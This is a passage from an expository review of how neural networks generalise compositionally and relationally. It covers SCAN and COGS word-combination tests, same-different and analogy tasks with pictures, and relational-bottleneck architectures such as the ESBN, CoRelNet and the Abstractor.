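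The most direct way to answer the objection is to show the network that "jump" combines with other words. Patel and colleagues replaced the solo example with a single compound one, such as "jump twice", and their standard networks still scored close to zero. However, the recurrent network with attention that had scored 12.5% reached 58.2% when its training set contained one compound as well as the solo example. The objection therefore explains some of the failure, but not all of it.

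A later version of SCAN avoids the problem by withholding one combination of two words that each appear in many other combinations during training. The training data includes "around left", "opposite right" and many other phrases with "left" and "right", but not "around right". These phrases provide plenty of evidence that the two directions work alike. An LSTM still scored only 2.5%, and the convolutional network scored 56.7%.

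The standard transformer, which had failed badly on "jump", scored 97.6% here, while syntactic attention, which had done well on "jump", fell to 28.9%. The dictionaries' scores also varied. The simplest rule gave 95%, but the other three gave 2% or less, because "around" had only ever occurred with "left" and some of the counting methods assigned it the meaning of a left turn. The ranking of the architectures changed so much between two tests in the same tiny language that it makes little sense to say that one of them generalises and another does not.

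### More verbs in the training set

SCAN has only three ordinary verbs besides "jump", so a network has little evidence that verbs form a general class. Patel and colleagues added new ones, such as "swim" and "clap", which behaved exactly like "walk". They kept the training set no larger than before, and "jump" still appeared only once, on its own. As the number of verbs grew, both LSTMs and transformers became nearly perfect on the original test. With 100 ordinary verbs, a transformer learned ten new verbs from one solo example each and scored 94.5% on compound commands containing them.

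This may work because a network tends to treat words alike when their embeddings, its internal codes for them, are similar. In Lake and Baroni's recurrent network, the embedding of "run" was similar to that of "look" (0.73, where 1 is the maximum), while the closest match for "jump" reached only 0.15. Patel and colleagues found that the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as they added more verbs.

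The extra verbs have to appear in enough different commands. The networks struggled again when most of these verbs had only one compound example each. Larger networks did worse than smaller ones, probably because they could memorise such a small training set.

This is the strongest evidence that the original result underestimated standard networks. The architecture and the single example stayed the same, and changing the other training data raised the score from almost nothing to almost perfect. Specialised designs still have an advantage because they succeed with three verbs.

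### Words in one grammatical role

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a similar test with more natural sentences. The network translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A crocodile blessed William", the formula means that there is a crocodile and a blessing, that the crocodile does the blessing and that William receives it. Some of the test words appear in training only on their own, as in SCAN, but others appear in sentences, always in the same grammatical role. For instance, a noun that appears only as a subject in training appears as an object in the test. Because training shows such a noun in a sentence, it can't be mistaken for a word that doesn't combine with others.

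LSTMs and transformers scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on sentences that required generalisation. The result varied by several points depending on the random starting weights. Akyürek and Andreas later got 51% from a plain LSTM, 66% by letting it copy words from the sentence into the formula, and 82% with a dictionary.

A single COGS score mixes two abilities, though. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) separates cases with a known word in a new place, which amount to filling in fixed templates, from cases with a new sentence structure. For example, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" may appear only as an object in training and then as a subject in the test. Only the first ability has much to do with learning a word from one use. Scores also depend on how the test's formulas are written, and *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental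 details of the notation that have a large effect.

COGS also has a larger set of comparable words for a model to learn from than SCAN does. It has 80 ordinary verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names, alongside the few that appear in isolation. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these words from the training set, the transformer's score on new words fell, consistent with their SCAN results.

### Practice at learning words

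A network that has already learned how verbs work should learn a new one easily. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then on the original SCAN training set with its three verbs. The transformer did very badly on "jump" when all its weights could change in the second stage, but almost perfectly when only the embeddings and output layer could change. It had learned a usable rule in the first stage, but further training on three verbs evidently destroyed that rule unless the researchers froze the other weights.

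Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that networks might learn such rules by practicing on many related tasks, and in 2023 they published a system in *Nature* that is trained this way, using meta-learning. Each training episode assigns its own meanings to the words. The network gets a few worked examples in its input and has to carry out new commands that use the same words.

On puzzles much like Colors, the trained network was about as accurate as people and made some of the same kinds of mistake. It also solved almost all of the "jump" test. But it had learned only the kinds of generalisation it had practised, and it failed when answers were longer than those in its training and on new sentence structures in COGS. The network also saw the example of "jump" in its input instead of its training set, which is different from learning the verb through its weights.

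### When success is guaranteed

Several specialised methods had solved the "jump" test by 2021. The test can't reveal much about today's large language models, because they already know how English speakers use "jump" and the SCAN dataset has been public for years. It is still hard for small networks trained from scratch. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) used an automatic procedure to find recurring templates in the commands and replace words such as "jump" with numbered slots before training. Their small transformer scored 47.8%, partly because the procedure sometimes picked misleading templates. For example, "turn around right" looks like "walk around right", but its translation has a different form.

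Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves when a network that gets all its training examples right is certain to get the test right too. The steps of the network's computation must match the steps of the task, and its internal codes must make exactly the distinctions the task needs. The proof assumes that the test only recombines steps whose inputs have all occurred in training.

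Li applies this to a network from 2019 that, like syntactic attention, gives every word one code for its meaning and another for its role in the command. Training adds random noise to each code h and a penalty to the loss:

h′ = h + noise, loss′ = loss + β‖h‖²

The noise blurs codes that are close together, and the penalty stops them from spreading far apart. Keeping codes distinct therefore increases the penalty, so at the optimum the network makes only the distinctions required to get the training commands right. "Run", "walk" and "look" all behave alike, so they share a role code. A separate role code for "jump" would increase the penalty without improving any training answer, so "jump" gets the same code as the others. The attention for "jump twice" is then identical to that for "run twice", and falls on the first word at both steps. The meaning code of "jump" gives JUMP each time, so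 the answer is JUMP JUMP.

In this network, a preference for few distinctions determines whether "jump" combines. The guarantee, however, depends on Li's idealised assumptions that attention always falls on exactly one word and that commands with the same role codes have answers of the same length. It also requires training to reach the true minimum, which gradient descent may not do. A network that does not meet the condition may still pass the test, but is not guaranteed to.

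Li also tried the condition on a much smaller task, determining whether an odd number of three binary digits are 1. The network trained on six of the eight possible inputs and was tested on the other two. A network that met the whole condition got both right in all 25 runs. Removing the matching architecture, two of the training examples, or the noise and penalty reduced the test score to 0%, although the network still got every training example right.

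## Same-or-different judgements and shape analogies in pictures

SCAN gives a network separate words. A picture is a grid of pixels, so a network judging whether two shapes are the same must also work out where each shape is. From 2018 on, several groups found that convolutional networks either could not learn this judgement or could not apply it to new shapes, and many readers blamed the architecture. Researchers later trained similar networks differently and got very different results.

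Most of these studies train the network on thousands or millions of labelled pictures before asking it to judge unfamiliar shapes, so they are not one-example tests. Whatever the network learns about "same" during training is stored in its weights.

### How convolutional networks got their reputation

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 visual puzzles in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). In each puzzle, the network has to decide whether a few black outlines obey a rule. With a million training images per puzzle, the networks learned many of the rules about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on the rules about sameness. In the hardest puzzle, one shape must be the other's mirror image, and even the best network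 scored about the same as guessing, though people work out that rule from about six examples.

These puzzles also differ in how they look, so the researchers built a second test that used the same images for both kinds of rule. Each image contained small square patterns of random pixels, usually two. One task was to judge whether any patterns were identical, and the other was to judge whether they were arranged horizontally or vertically. The network learned the arrangement task almost immediately in every run. Whether it learned sameness depended on the size of the area in which the patterns could appear. When that area was more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the ten runs stayed at chance through 20 million images.

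Making the patterns bigger did not make the task harder, which would be surprising if the network were memorising them. A pattern of 3 × 3 pixels has 2⁹ = 512 versions, while one of 7 × 7 has 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion. Hardly any of the larger patterns can have appeared twice in training, so the successful runs must have compared patterns that were new to the network. The difficulty came from the number of possible positions. A 4 × 4 pattern fits into a 30 × 30 area in 27 × 27 = 729 places, and into a 180 × 180 area in 177 × 177 = 31,329.

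Kim and colleagues suggest that the network learns "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the picture from another so that identical patterns cancel out. Each template works for only one arrangement of the two patterns, so a larger area requires many more templates. This is a guess based on how training went, but another of their experiments supports it. They put each pattern in its own image, ran each image through its own copy of the convolutional layers, and passed both results to a classifier. This "Siamese" network learned to judge sameness within five million images, however large the area was. It did not solve the original problem, because the researchers had separated the objects by hand, but comparing two shapes seems easy for a convolutional network once something else has separated them.

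The transfer test that Ricci and colleagues contrasted with the ducklings used a relation network, which has an added component that compares every pair of locations in the picture. Its training pictures left out one of 12 possible objects (two shapes in six colours). The network reached about 90% on the training objects but stayed at chance on pictures with the missing object, even though that object's colour and shape had both appeared in training. Eleven training objects are very few, though, and Wright and Kelly's monkeys and pigeons also failed on new pictures when they had trained on only eight.

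Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that other researchers cited this work for the broader claim that networks without feedback connections cannot learn same-different relations. That claim was wrong even for convolutional networks. Nautilus reported that Funke and Borowski scored above 90% on the SVRT same-different task with a network of 50 layers instead of six. Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky (2023), in *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, cite scores above 99% for ResNets, deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. However, the new shapes in those tests were of the same kind as the training shapes.

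Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, tested networks on other kinds of shapes. They took ResNets already trained to classify more than a million photographs from the ImageNet collection and trained them further on 28,000 pictures of SVRT outlines. The networks could judge new pictures only if these resembled the training pictures pixel by pixel. Training on many kinds of shapes at once did not help the networks judge four kinds left out of training.

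Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, got poor results even on new shapes of the same kind. They made 20,000 pictures of pairs drawn from 20 rounded shapes and used 80% of them for training. AlexNet, an older and shallower network that had also learned to classify ImageNet photographs, reached 82% on the remaining pictures. On new shapes made by the same procedure it scored 58%, which is only five more correct answers than guessing would give on the 60 test pictures. On rectangles it scored 50% because it called every pair "same". Six students, given feedback after each answer, learned the rule within 150 pictures and did about as well on the new shapes and the rectangles as on the original shapes.

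ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, did even worse. It scored 50% on the trained shapes at first and only 56% after longer training. This is the reverse of the SVRT results, where ResNets were nearly perfect and AlexNet was at chance. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's fully connected layers help it relate distant parts of a picture, but that can't explain why ResNets did so well on SVRT. Baker and colleagues' task was somewhat harder, since two "same" shapes could differ in size. They also trained ResNet-50 with a step size 100 times larger than AlexNet's, and ten times larger than the one Puebla and Bowers later used to train it to 99% on SVRT outlines. The training settings may therefore explain a good part of this failure.

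### Pretrained vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and compares them through attention, so even its first layer can relate shapes that are far apart. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared a vision transformer with ResNet-50. They used four kinds of objects: SVRT-style squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes with textures, and photographs of objects. They trained each model on one kind and tested it on all four. Each training set had 6,400 pictures made from 1,200 objects, and none of the test objects appeared in training.

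Both architectures stayed at chance on new squiggles when they started from random weights. The best results came after CLIP pretraining, which trains a network to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles scored 99.6% on new squiggles and 97–99% on the other three kinds of objects, although one of the five runs did much worse.

The CLIP transformers also scored 80–90% on realistic 3D scenes without training on such scenes. In these scenes, two copies of an object could face different ways and never matched pixel for pixel, so the transformers cannot have been checking for identical pixels.

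The transformer architecture alone does not explain the advantage, which depended on the training pictures. After training on squiggles, the transformer averaged 97.8% on the three other kinds of objects, against 83.9% for ResNet-50 with CLIP pretraining. After training on handwritten characters, ResNet-50 led by 88.9% to 82.0%, and it also led after training on coloured shapes. The transformer scored exactly 50% on squiggles after training on coloured shapes or photographs.

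This is probably because colour and texture offer an easier way to tell objects apart. Tartaglini and colleagues tested the transformer on pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. It classified 89% of these pairs as "same" after training on coloured shapes, but only 2% after training on the same shapes in plain grey. The grey shapes forced it to compare outlines, as squiggles do.

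### Thirteen new kinds of pictures

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on SVRT outlines and tested them on 13 other sets of pictures, including filled polygons, arrows, rectangles and pairs of touching circles. They used the same-different task and three others. In the simplest of the three, the network picks which of two shapes matches a third. In another, it determines whether two pairs have the same relation, which is the hierarchical equality task that Geiger and colleagues gave to MLPs. The last is relational match-to-sample. The training sets had 28,000 pictures for the same-different and shape-matching tasks, 98,000 for comparing pairs and 196,000 for relational match-to-sample.

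ResNet-50 was the baseline. Most of the other networks have a mechanism for separating objects, so the paper calls them object-centric. Two of them use slot attention, in which a fixed number of "slots" compete for parts of the picture until, ideally, each slot holds one object. One of these passes the slots to a relation network, and the other (OCRAbs) compares them through inner products. OCRA processes the picture in a series of glimpses, and GAMR moves its attention from place to place and stores the results in a memory. The paper also includes two vision transformers, one with CLIP pretraining and one that applies its layers repeatedly. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 new sets, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

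| Network | Matching a shape | Same-different | Comparing two pairs | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| Slots with relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

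Separating the objects helps with matching a shape, but the advantage shrinks as the tasks get harder. The last two networks in the table could not learn the two hardest tasks even on the training outlines, and OCRA learned them only partly. Puebla and Bowers also checked which pixels influenced the answers. Most of the object-centric networks relied on the objects and ignored the background, so failure to find the objects can't fully explain the poor results. The Siamese network's success had suggested that comparison is easy once the objects are separated, but that network was tested only on pictures of the kind it was trained on.

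More variety in training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP transformer on nine kinds of pictures and tested them on four others. On the new kinds, GAMR and the CLIP transformer did fairly well at matching a shape, but on the other tasks all three models did much worse than on the kinds they had trained on.

Puebla and Bowers roughly agree with Tartaglini and colleagues about which pictures cause trouble, although they present the CLIP transformer's 72.7% on the same-different task as a refutation of that group's work. Tartaglini and colleagues tested their best transformer on the 13 kinds of pictures from the 2022 study. It was nearly perfect on seven, and failed or did noticeably worse on the other six. When it failed, it almost always called different objects "same".

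They give two reasons for this. In three of the difficult sets, the "different" objects are mirror images of each other, and the transformer seems to treat mirror images as the same. To test this, they made new pictures in which every "different" pair was an object and its reflection. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% on handwritten characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. Pretraining often includes flipped copies of pictures, which would teach a network to ignore reflection. A person who had not been told whether reflections count as different might also treat them as the same.

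The other reason is that the transformer, like the MLPs of Geiger and colleagues, treats any two objects that are similar enough as the same. Its threshold works for squiggles, which differ a lot from one another, but is too loose for rectangles that differ only slightly in their proportions.

This can only be part of the explanation. Tartaglini and colleagues also used a score that depends only on whether the network rates "same" pairs higher than "different" ones, regardless of the threshold. On rectangles and straight lines, the transformer scored only slightly above chance, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

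### The same network with different training

Nautilus reported that Puebla thought more data or cleverer training would not give convolutional networks this ability. "It's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem", he said, unless researchers added something else to them. Funke warned against concluding that convolutional networks in general cannot learn the concept. The DeepMind researcher Adam Santoro agreed that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent.

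Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, tested directly whether cleverer training would help. They trained Kim and colleagues' small networks, which had two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining, on ten types of shapes: the SVRT outlines and nine of Puebla and Bowers's other types. They trained each network in two ways on the same pictures, probably about 100,000 in all.

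Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that gives the smallest total error over all shape types t:

L_conventional = Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

The alternative is a form of meta-learning called MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning). It looks for starting weights θ that give a small error after a further step of learning:

L_MAML = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in weight space in which the error on type t rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The weights θ themselves may give poor answers, because only the network's performance after the step from θ to φₜ counts.

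The formula uses the same symbol for the error before and after the step, but the two errors are measured on different pictures. Training consists of episodes, each with a single type of shape. An episode has a support set of four, six, eight or ten labelled pictures, half of them "same", and three query pictures. A copy of the network is trained for one step on the support set and then classifies the query pictures. MAML changes the starting weights so that the copy would have made fewer errors on the query pictures. For ordinary training, the researchers pooled the support and query pictures from all the episodes.

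A short calculation shows why this might favour the relation. For a small step,

L_query(θ − α∇L_support(θ)) ≈ L_query(θ) − α ∇L_query(θ) · ∇L_support(θ)

The first term on the right is the ordinary error on the queries. The second is the inner product of two gradients, and it lowers the loss when both point the same way, so that a correction learned from the support pictures also improves the answers to the queries. Learning to compare the two shapes in a picture helps with both the support pictures and the queries, while learning about the angles in one polygon does little for a picture of two other polygons. Gupta and colleagues give this explanation in words, but they did not examine the trained networks to confirm it.

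After ordinary training, all three networks were at chance on average, even on new pictures of the types they had trained on, though the two-layer network reached 99% on one type and 80% on another. With MAML, the two-layer network was still at chance on most types, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. The advantage of the deeper network was therefore visible only with MAML.

The researchers then left one type out of training at a time and tested the six-layer network on it. The network scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten types. The exceptions were arrows, scrambled polygons and a set called "lines", in which the different objects are mirror images of each other. It did worst on "lines" but still scored above chance, while much larger pretrained ResNets had scored at chance.

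These results refute the claim that small convolutional networks cannot learn a same-different judgement that transfers to new types of shapes. A failed training run shows that this kind of training did not find weights that solve the task, but such weights may still exist in the same architecture, as they do in the MLP.

However, the transfer is less impressive than 95% suggests. Of the ten types, the filled, open, thick-lined and randomly coloured shapes are all variations on the same irregular polygons, so a network trained without one of these was still trained on the others. The three types with lower scores are among those that look least like the rest, and the study did not include the rectangles, straight lines and touching shapes on which the CLIP transformer had failed.

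At test time, the network also takes a learning step on four to ten labelled pictures of the unfamiliar type before it answers, so this is not a one-example test. Even four pictures include two "same" and two "different" pairs, from which the network could learn how large a difference has to be, or whether a reflection counts as one. The ordinary networks and the CLIP transformer judged new types of shapes without any labelled examples of them.

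### One sequence as the example

In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) tested a network on pictures with a single in-context example. The example is a source sequence of three panels that follow a relation. The network also gets two panels of a target sequence and chooses the third from four options. For instance, the number of shapes might increase steadily in the source sequence, and the network has to apply the same relation to the target sequence by choosing a panel where the lines continue to darken. The test uses four relations (progression, AND, OR and XOR) and applies them to seven properties of the shapes and lines, such as size, colour, number and position.

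Success depended mostly on how the researchers chose the wrong options for the 600,000 training questions. Suppose the first target panel has shapes in positions 1 and 2, and the second has shapes in positions 2 and 3. OR then gives a third panel with shapes in positions 1, 2 and 3, AND gives only position 2, and XOR gives positions 1 and 3. If the source sequence follows OR and the wrong options are random, usually only the right answer completes any relation, so the network can pick it without using the source. If the wrong options include the AND and XOR answers, the network needs the source to pick the right one. Mixing ABA and ABB problems has the same purpose in the syllable test.

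Hill and colleagues confirmed that this shortcut exists by training a network that never received the source sequence. It got 97% of the questions right when the wrong options were random, and 32% when every wrong option completed some other relation. Guessing would score 25%.

The transfer tests compared training with the harder options to training with random ones, using a convolutional network that passed its description of each panel to a recurrent network. In one test, the network had practised with both properties but had never transferred a relation from the first to the second. It scored 83% with the harder options and 58% with random ones. When one of the properties was new, the scores were about 80% and 60%. The gap was largest, 93% against 45%, for values between those used in training, such as an intermediate shade. Values beyond the training range were difficult with either method,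 and even a mixture of both kinds of training question gave only 62%.

Wrong options that are hard to rule out are easy to make only if the researchers already know all the possible relations. Hill and colleagues therefore tried using a network to find them, in a version of the task with lists of numbers. A network trained with random wrong options scored 25%, no better than guessing, and one trained with options built from the known relations scored 89%. When the researchers generated many random options and trained the network only on those it rated most likely to be correct, it scored 77%. Training with options from a second network, which learned to produce misleading ones, gave a score of 62%.

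The researchers also compared four architectures on a mixture of easy and hard questions about the pictures. All four did better after training with the hard options, but a version of the relation network rose from 72% to 95%, while a ResNet-50 rose only from 77% to 82%. The relation network had the lowest average of the four after training with random options, though its results varied a lot from run to run, and the highest after training with hard options. The architecture did make a difference, but researchers who trained only with random options would not have identified the best one.

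## Networks built to keep relations apart from objects

In most of the networks described so far, information about the particular shapes or words reaches the layer that gives the answer, so training can tie the answer to them. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb and colleagues designed for their picture problems, keeps descriptions of the pictures from the part that produces the answer. That part receives only a signal about which earlier picture the current one resembles, and how closely.

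### Two streams and a memory

The ESBN takes in the pictures of a problem one at a time. In one stream, an encoder made of convolutional and fully connected layers turns each picture into a code z of 128 numbers. The other stream is the controller, an LSTM that works out the answer. The two streams meet only in a memory with two columns, where each row pairs the code of a picture with a label that the controller has produced. (The original paper calls the label a key and the code a value. The 2023 review by Webb and colleagues swaps the two terms.)

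When picture t arrives, the network compares its code with the code in every row i of the memory, using the inner product:

sᵢ = zᵢ · zₜ

It turns the scores into weights wᵢ, which add up to 1 and are largest for the best match. It also turns each score into a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. The memory then returns

rₜ = g · Σᵢ wᵢ (kᵢ, cᵢ)

where kᵢ is the label in row i and g is a gate set by the controller. The controller gets rₜ at its next step, and the network adds a new row with zₜ and a new label.

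The network uses confidence values because the memory's weights always add up to 1, so the memory returns a label even when nothing matches. If it has only one row, it returns that row's label whatever the new picture is. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence values, the network scored 50% on the same-different task, but it did as well as before on identity rules, where finding the best match is enough.

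Suppose now that the syllables stand for pictures. A problem shows "ga ti ga", then "wo fe", then the four options "fe", "wo", "de" and "ko". The controller could solve it like this:

1. "Ga" arrives when the memory is empty, so nothing comes back. The network stores its code with a label that works as "first picture".
2. "Ti" matches nothing, so "first picture" comes back with low confidence. The network stores "ti" as "second picture".
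3. "Ga" matches the first row, and "first picture" comes back with high confidence. The pattern must be ABA, since ABB would have brought back "second picture".
4. "Wo" and "fe" match nothing. The network stores them as "fourth picture" and "fifth picture".
5. Among the options, "fe" brings back "fifth picture" and "wo" brings back "fourth picture", while "de" and "ko" match nothing. Under ABA the right option is the one that brings back "fourth picture", so the controller picks the second option.

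With "dog cat dog, plane car ?" and the options in the same order, the controller would receive practically the same signals. It can't learn anything specific to "ga" because it never receives the code for "ga".

Webb and colleagues checked whether the labels work this way, using a network trained on a related task with only five characters. The labels for the first three pictures formed three tight clusters, one for each position. The clusters were almost the same for new characters as for the training characters.

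### Training on five characters

Each of the 100 pictures shows a different written character. The tasks include same-different, relational match-to-sample, identity rules (ABA, ABB and AAA) and distribution-of-three. In distribution-of-three, the first row has three different characters, and the second has the same three in any order with the last one missing. The network has to pick the missing character from four options.

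The table gives per cent accuracy in the hardest condition of each task, in which the networks trained on only five characters, or two in the same-different task, and were tested only on the remaining characters. Two characters allow only four training problems.

| Network | Same-different | Relational match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
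| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| PrediNet | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Relation Net | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The Relation Net is the relation network from the picture studies, and PrediNet is another design meant to represent relations explicitly. The Neural Turing Machine is the most informative comparison because, like the ESBN, it has an LSTM controller and an external memory, but its controller receives the picture codes directly. Its scores are close to the plain LSTM's on three of the four tasks. An external memory is therefore not enough without separating the controller from the picture codes. The ESBN also learned much faster, in 100 to 200 weight updates, while the others generally needed thousands or tens of thousands on the three harder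 tasks.

The gap is largest when there are very few training characters. With 15 characters, every network in the table except the Relation Net scored 89% or more on new characters under identity rules. The transformer needed only five to score 100% on the same-different task. The Relation Net scored about 41% on identity rules even when tested on familiar characters, but at least 89% when trained on ten times as many problems. Webb and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which a Neural Turing Machine transferred a learned structure to new objects after training on a much denser sample of possible objects. Networks that don't keep relations apart from objects can thus compensate with more varied training data, much as the pigeons and monkeys did.

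The 2023 review also compares the networks with children, who learn to count out one, two, three and four objects slowly and then learn larger numbers quickly. The ESBN's learning also sped up sharply, at about five. A transformer took about the same time to learn each number, and an LSTM took longer with each new one.

### What normalisation contributes

All the scores in the table depend on an extra step between the encoder and the rest of the network. Temporal context normalisation rescales each number in a picture's code relative to the other pictures in the same problem:

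z′ₜ = (zₜ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the problem's pictures.

The effect is easy to work out for the same-different task because it has only two pictures. If the pictures are identical, every number equals its mean, so both codes become all zeros. If the pictures differ, a number that was 10 in one code and 2 in the other becomes +1 and −1, and so does a number that was 70 in one and 69 in the other. (This ignores a learned rescaling and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The inner product of the two codes is then 0 for any identical pair and negative for any different pair.

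Most of the task is therefore done before the controller has learned anything, which helps explain how four training problems could be enough. The other networks also get zeros for every identical pair, but each new "different" pair gives them an unfamiliar pattern of positive and negative values. The ESBN doesn't have to interpret that pattern because the inner product adds it up into a single number.

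Without normalisation, the ESBN stayed at 50% on the same-different task even with familiar characters, probably because its raw codes contain no negative numbers, so different pictures also get high scores and the confidence is close to 1 for every pair. With five training characters, it fell to 51% on relational match-to-sample and 62% on distribution-of-three.

But it still scored 95.2% on identity rules, while the transformer, the next best network without normalisation, scored 38.6%. This is the best evidence that the two streams themselves matter. However, Webb and colleagues did little to tune the networks without normalisation and say that some might have done better with more training.

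Normalisation can also reveal part of a problem's structure. In relational match-to-sample, the researchers normalised each pair of pictures separately, which in effect gives the network information about which pictures belong together.

### Passing on only similarities

In their review, Webb and colleagues generalised the idea as the "relational bottleneck", any mechanism that passes only relations from perception to the later stages of reasoning. For objects x₁ to x_N, those stages receive the values r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all pairs and nothing about any xᵢ on its own.

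Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, reduced this to a very simple network called CoRelNet. It has no memory and no recurrent controller. It encodes and normalises all the pictures, puts their codes into the rows of a table Z, and computes

R = softmax(ZZᵀ)

ZZᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of codes, and softmax rescales each row to sum to 1. An MLP receives only R.

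If the inner product is 4 for identical pictures and 0 for different ones, the first and third rows of R for "ga ti ga" are about (0.50, 0.01, 0.50), and the second is about (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). "Wo fe wo" gives the same matrix, so an MLP that has learned to recognise ABA from "ga ti ga" will also recognise it in "wo fe wo".

Identity is lost because inner products depend only on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them. If a rotation Q turns all the codes together, then

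(Qzᵢ) · (Qzⱼ) = zᵢ · zⱼ

and R stays the same, although every code is now different. Some information about particular objects can still get through, since one picture may have a longer code than another or be unusually similar to a third. CoRelNet seems to use such leftovers in a game where it must say whether the darker of two objects is on the left. Swapping the objects changes the right answer but not their inner product, and yet it scored 99.2% on new shapes. It may have relied on the lengths of the codes or on how similar each object was to the blank squares.

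CoRelNet did better than the ESBN in all of these games, which use new shapes in a three-by-three grid. When the task was to judge whether two rows followed the same pattern, such as AAB, CoRelNet scored 97.7%, the ESBN 81.1% and a transformer 50.3%, which is chance. But when the network had to say separately whether two objects matched in colour and in shape, the transformer scored 89.1% and CoRelNet only 47.2%, because a single similarity score doesn't show which property matched.

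Kerg and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Giving the MLP the picture codes as well as R made it worse on new pictures. Replacing the inner product with a more flexible comparison, (W₁zᵢ) · (W₂zⱼ), where W₁ and W₂ are learned weight matrices, also made it worse. This version can reproduce the ordinary inner product if W₁ and W₂ are the same, but training did not produce that solution.

CoRelNet's performance also depends on its training data. After training on rows of four pictures with at most two different pictures in each row, it was nearly perfect on rows with three. Its accuracy fell when the researchers left both the ABAA and ABAB patterns out of the training set, but not when they left out only one.

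The Abstractor applies the bottleneck to attention. In ordinary attention, position i collects content computed from the objects themselves:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The Abstractor replaces that content with a learned vector sⱼ, which in the simplest version stands for position j and is the same whatever object is there:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ

The objects now influence the output only through R. The Abstractor computes R with separate search and matching vectors, so Rᵢⱼ can differ from Rⱼᵢ and express a one-way relation such as "greater than". According to the review, the Abstractor learned to sort objects faster than a transformer did. It can also compute several matrices at once, such as one for colour and one for shape.

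This flexibility has a drawback, because separate search and matching vectors made Kerg and colleagues' networks worse at judging sameness. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes a further design that feeds the relations from one stage into another, so that the network can compare relations with one another. Some attention heads in ordinary language models resemble the Abstractor, though nobody designed them to. Some plain MLPs also transfer what they learn about sameness to unseen symbols without any bottleneck.

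### Shifted shapes and single pixels

In Webb and colleagues' problems, two instances of the same character are identical in every pixel. Puebla and Bowers tested whether the ESBN depends on this by giving it outlines from the SVRT puzzles, with each shape in a separate image. When the shapes were centred, the network learned the same-different task in fewer than 20 passes through the training data and scored perfectly on all 13 of their other kinds of pictures. It could not learn the task at all when the shapes appeared at random positions.

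They also compared the encoder's weights before and after training and found no change, so all the learning had taken place in the controller. They then showed networks trained on the centred shapes pairs of random-noise images, the second a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted. The predicted probability of "same" was almost 1 for exact copies and dropped to almost 0 when a single pixel was inverted.

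Puebla and Bowers conclude that the ESBN takes a shortcut by comparing whole images and has no abstract concept of sameness. The unchanged encoder is not a serious problem by itself, since Webb and colleagues had already reported that the ESBN works with a random, untrained encoder. With such an encoder, the ESBN scored 100% on identity rules with five training characters, while a transformer scored 27.5%. If random codes already distinguish the pictures, training need not change them much. But an unchanged encoder does mean that the network has learned nothing about what makes two different images show the same shape.

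Normalisation may explain why one pixel matters so much. With only two pictures, it stretches any difference between their codes, however small, to +1 and −1. Puebla and Bowers probably kept this step, because the ESBN had never learned the same-different task without it. The CLIP transformer often makes the opposite mistake, accepting shapes as the same when they are merely similar.

Webb and others answered earlier criticism of this kind by saying that the ESBN presupposes a system that has already separated the objects. Puebla and Bowers reject this reply because their test put each object in its own image and the network still failed. They are right that separation isn't enough, since the ESBN also needs an encoder that gives a shape the same code wherever it appears.

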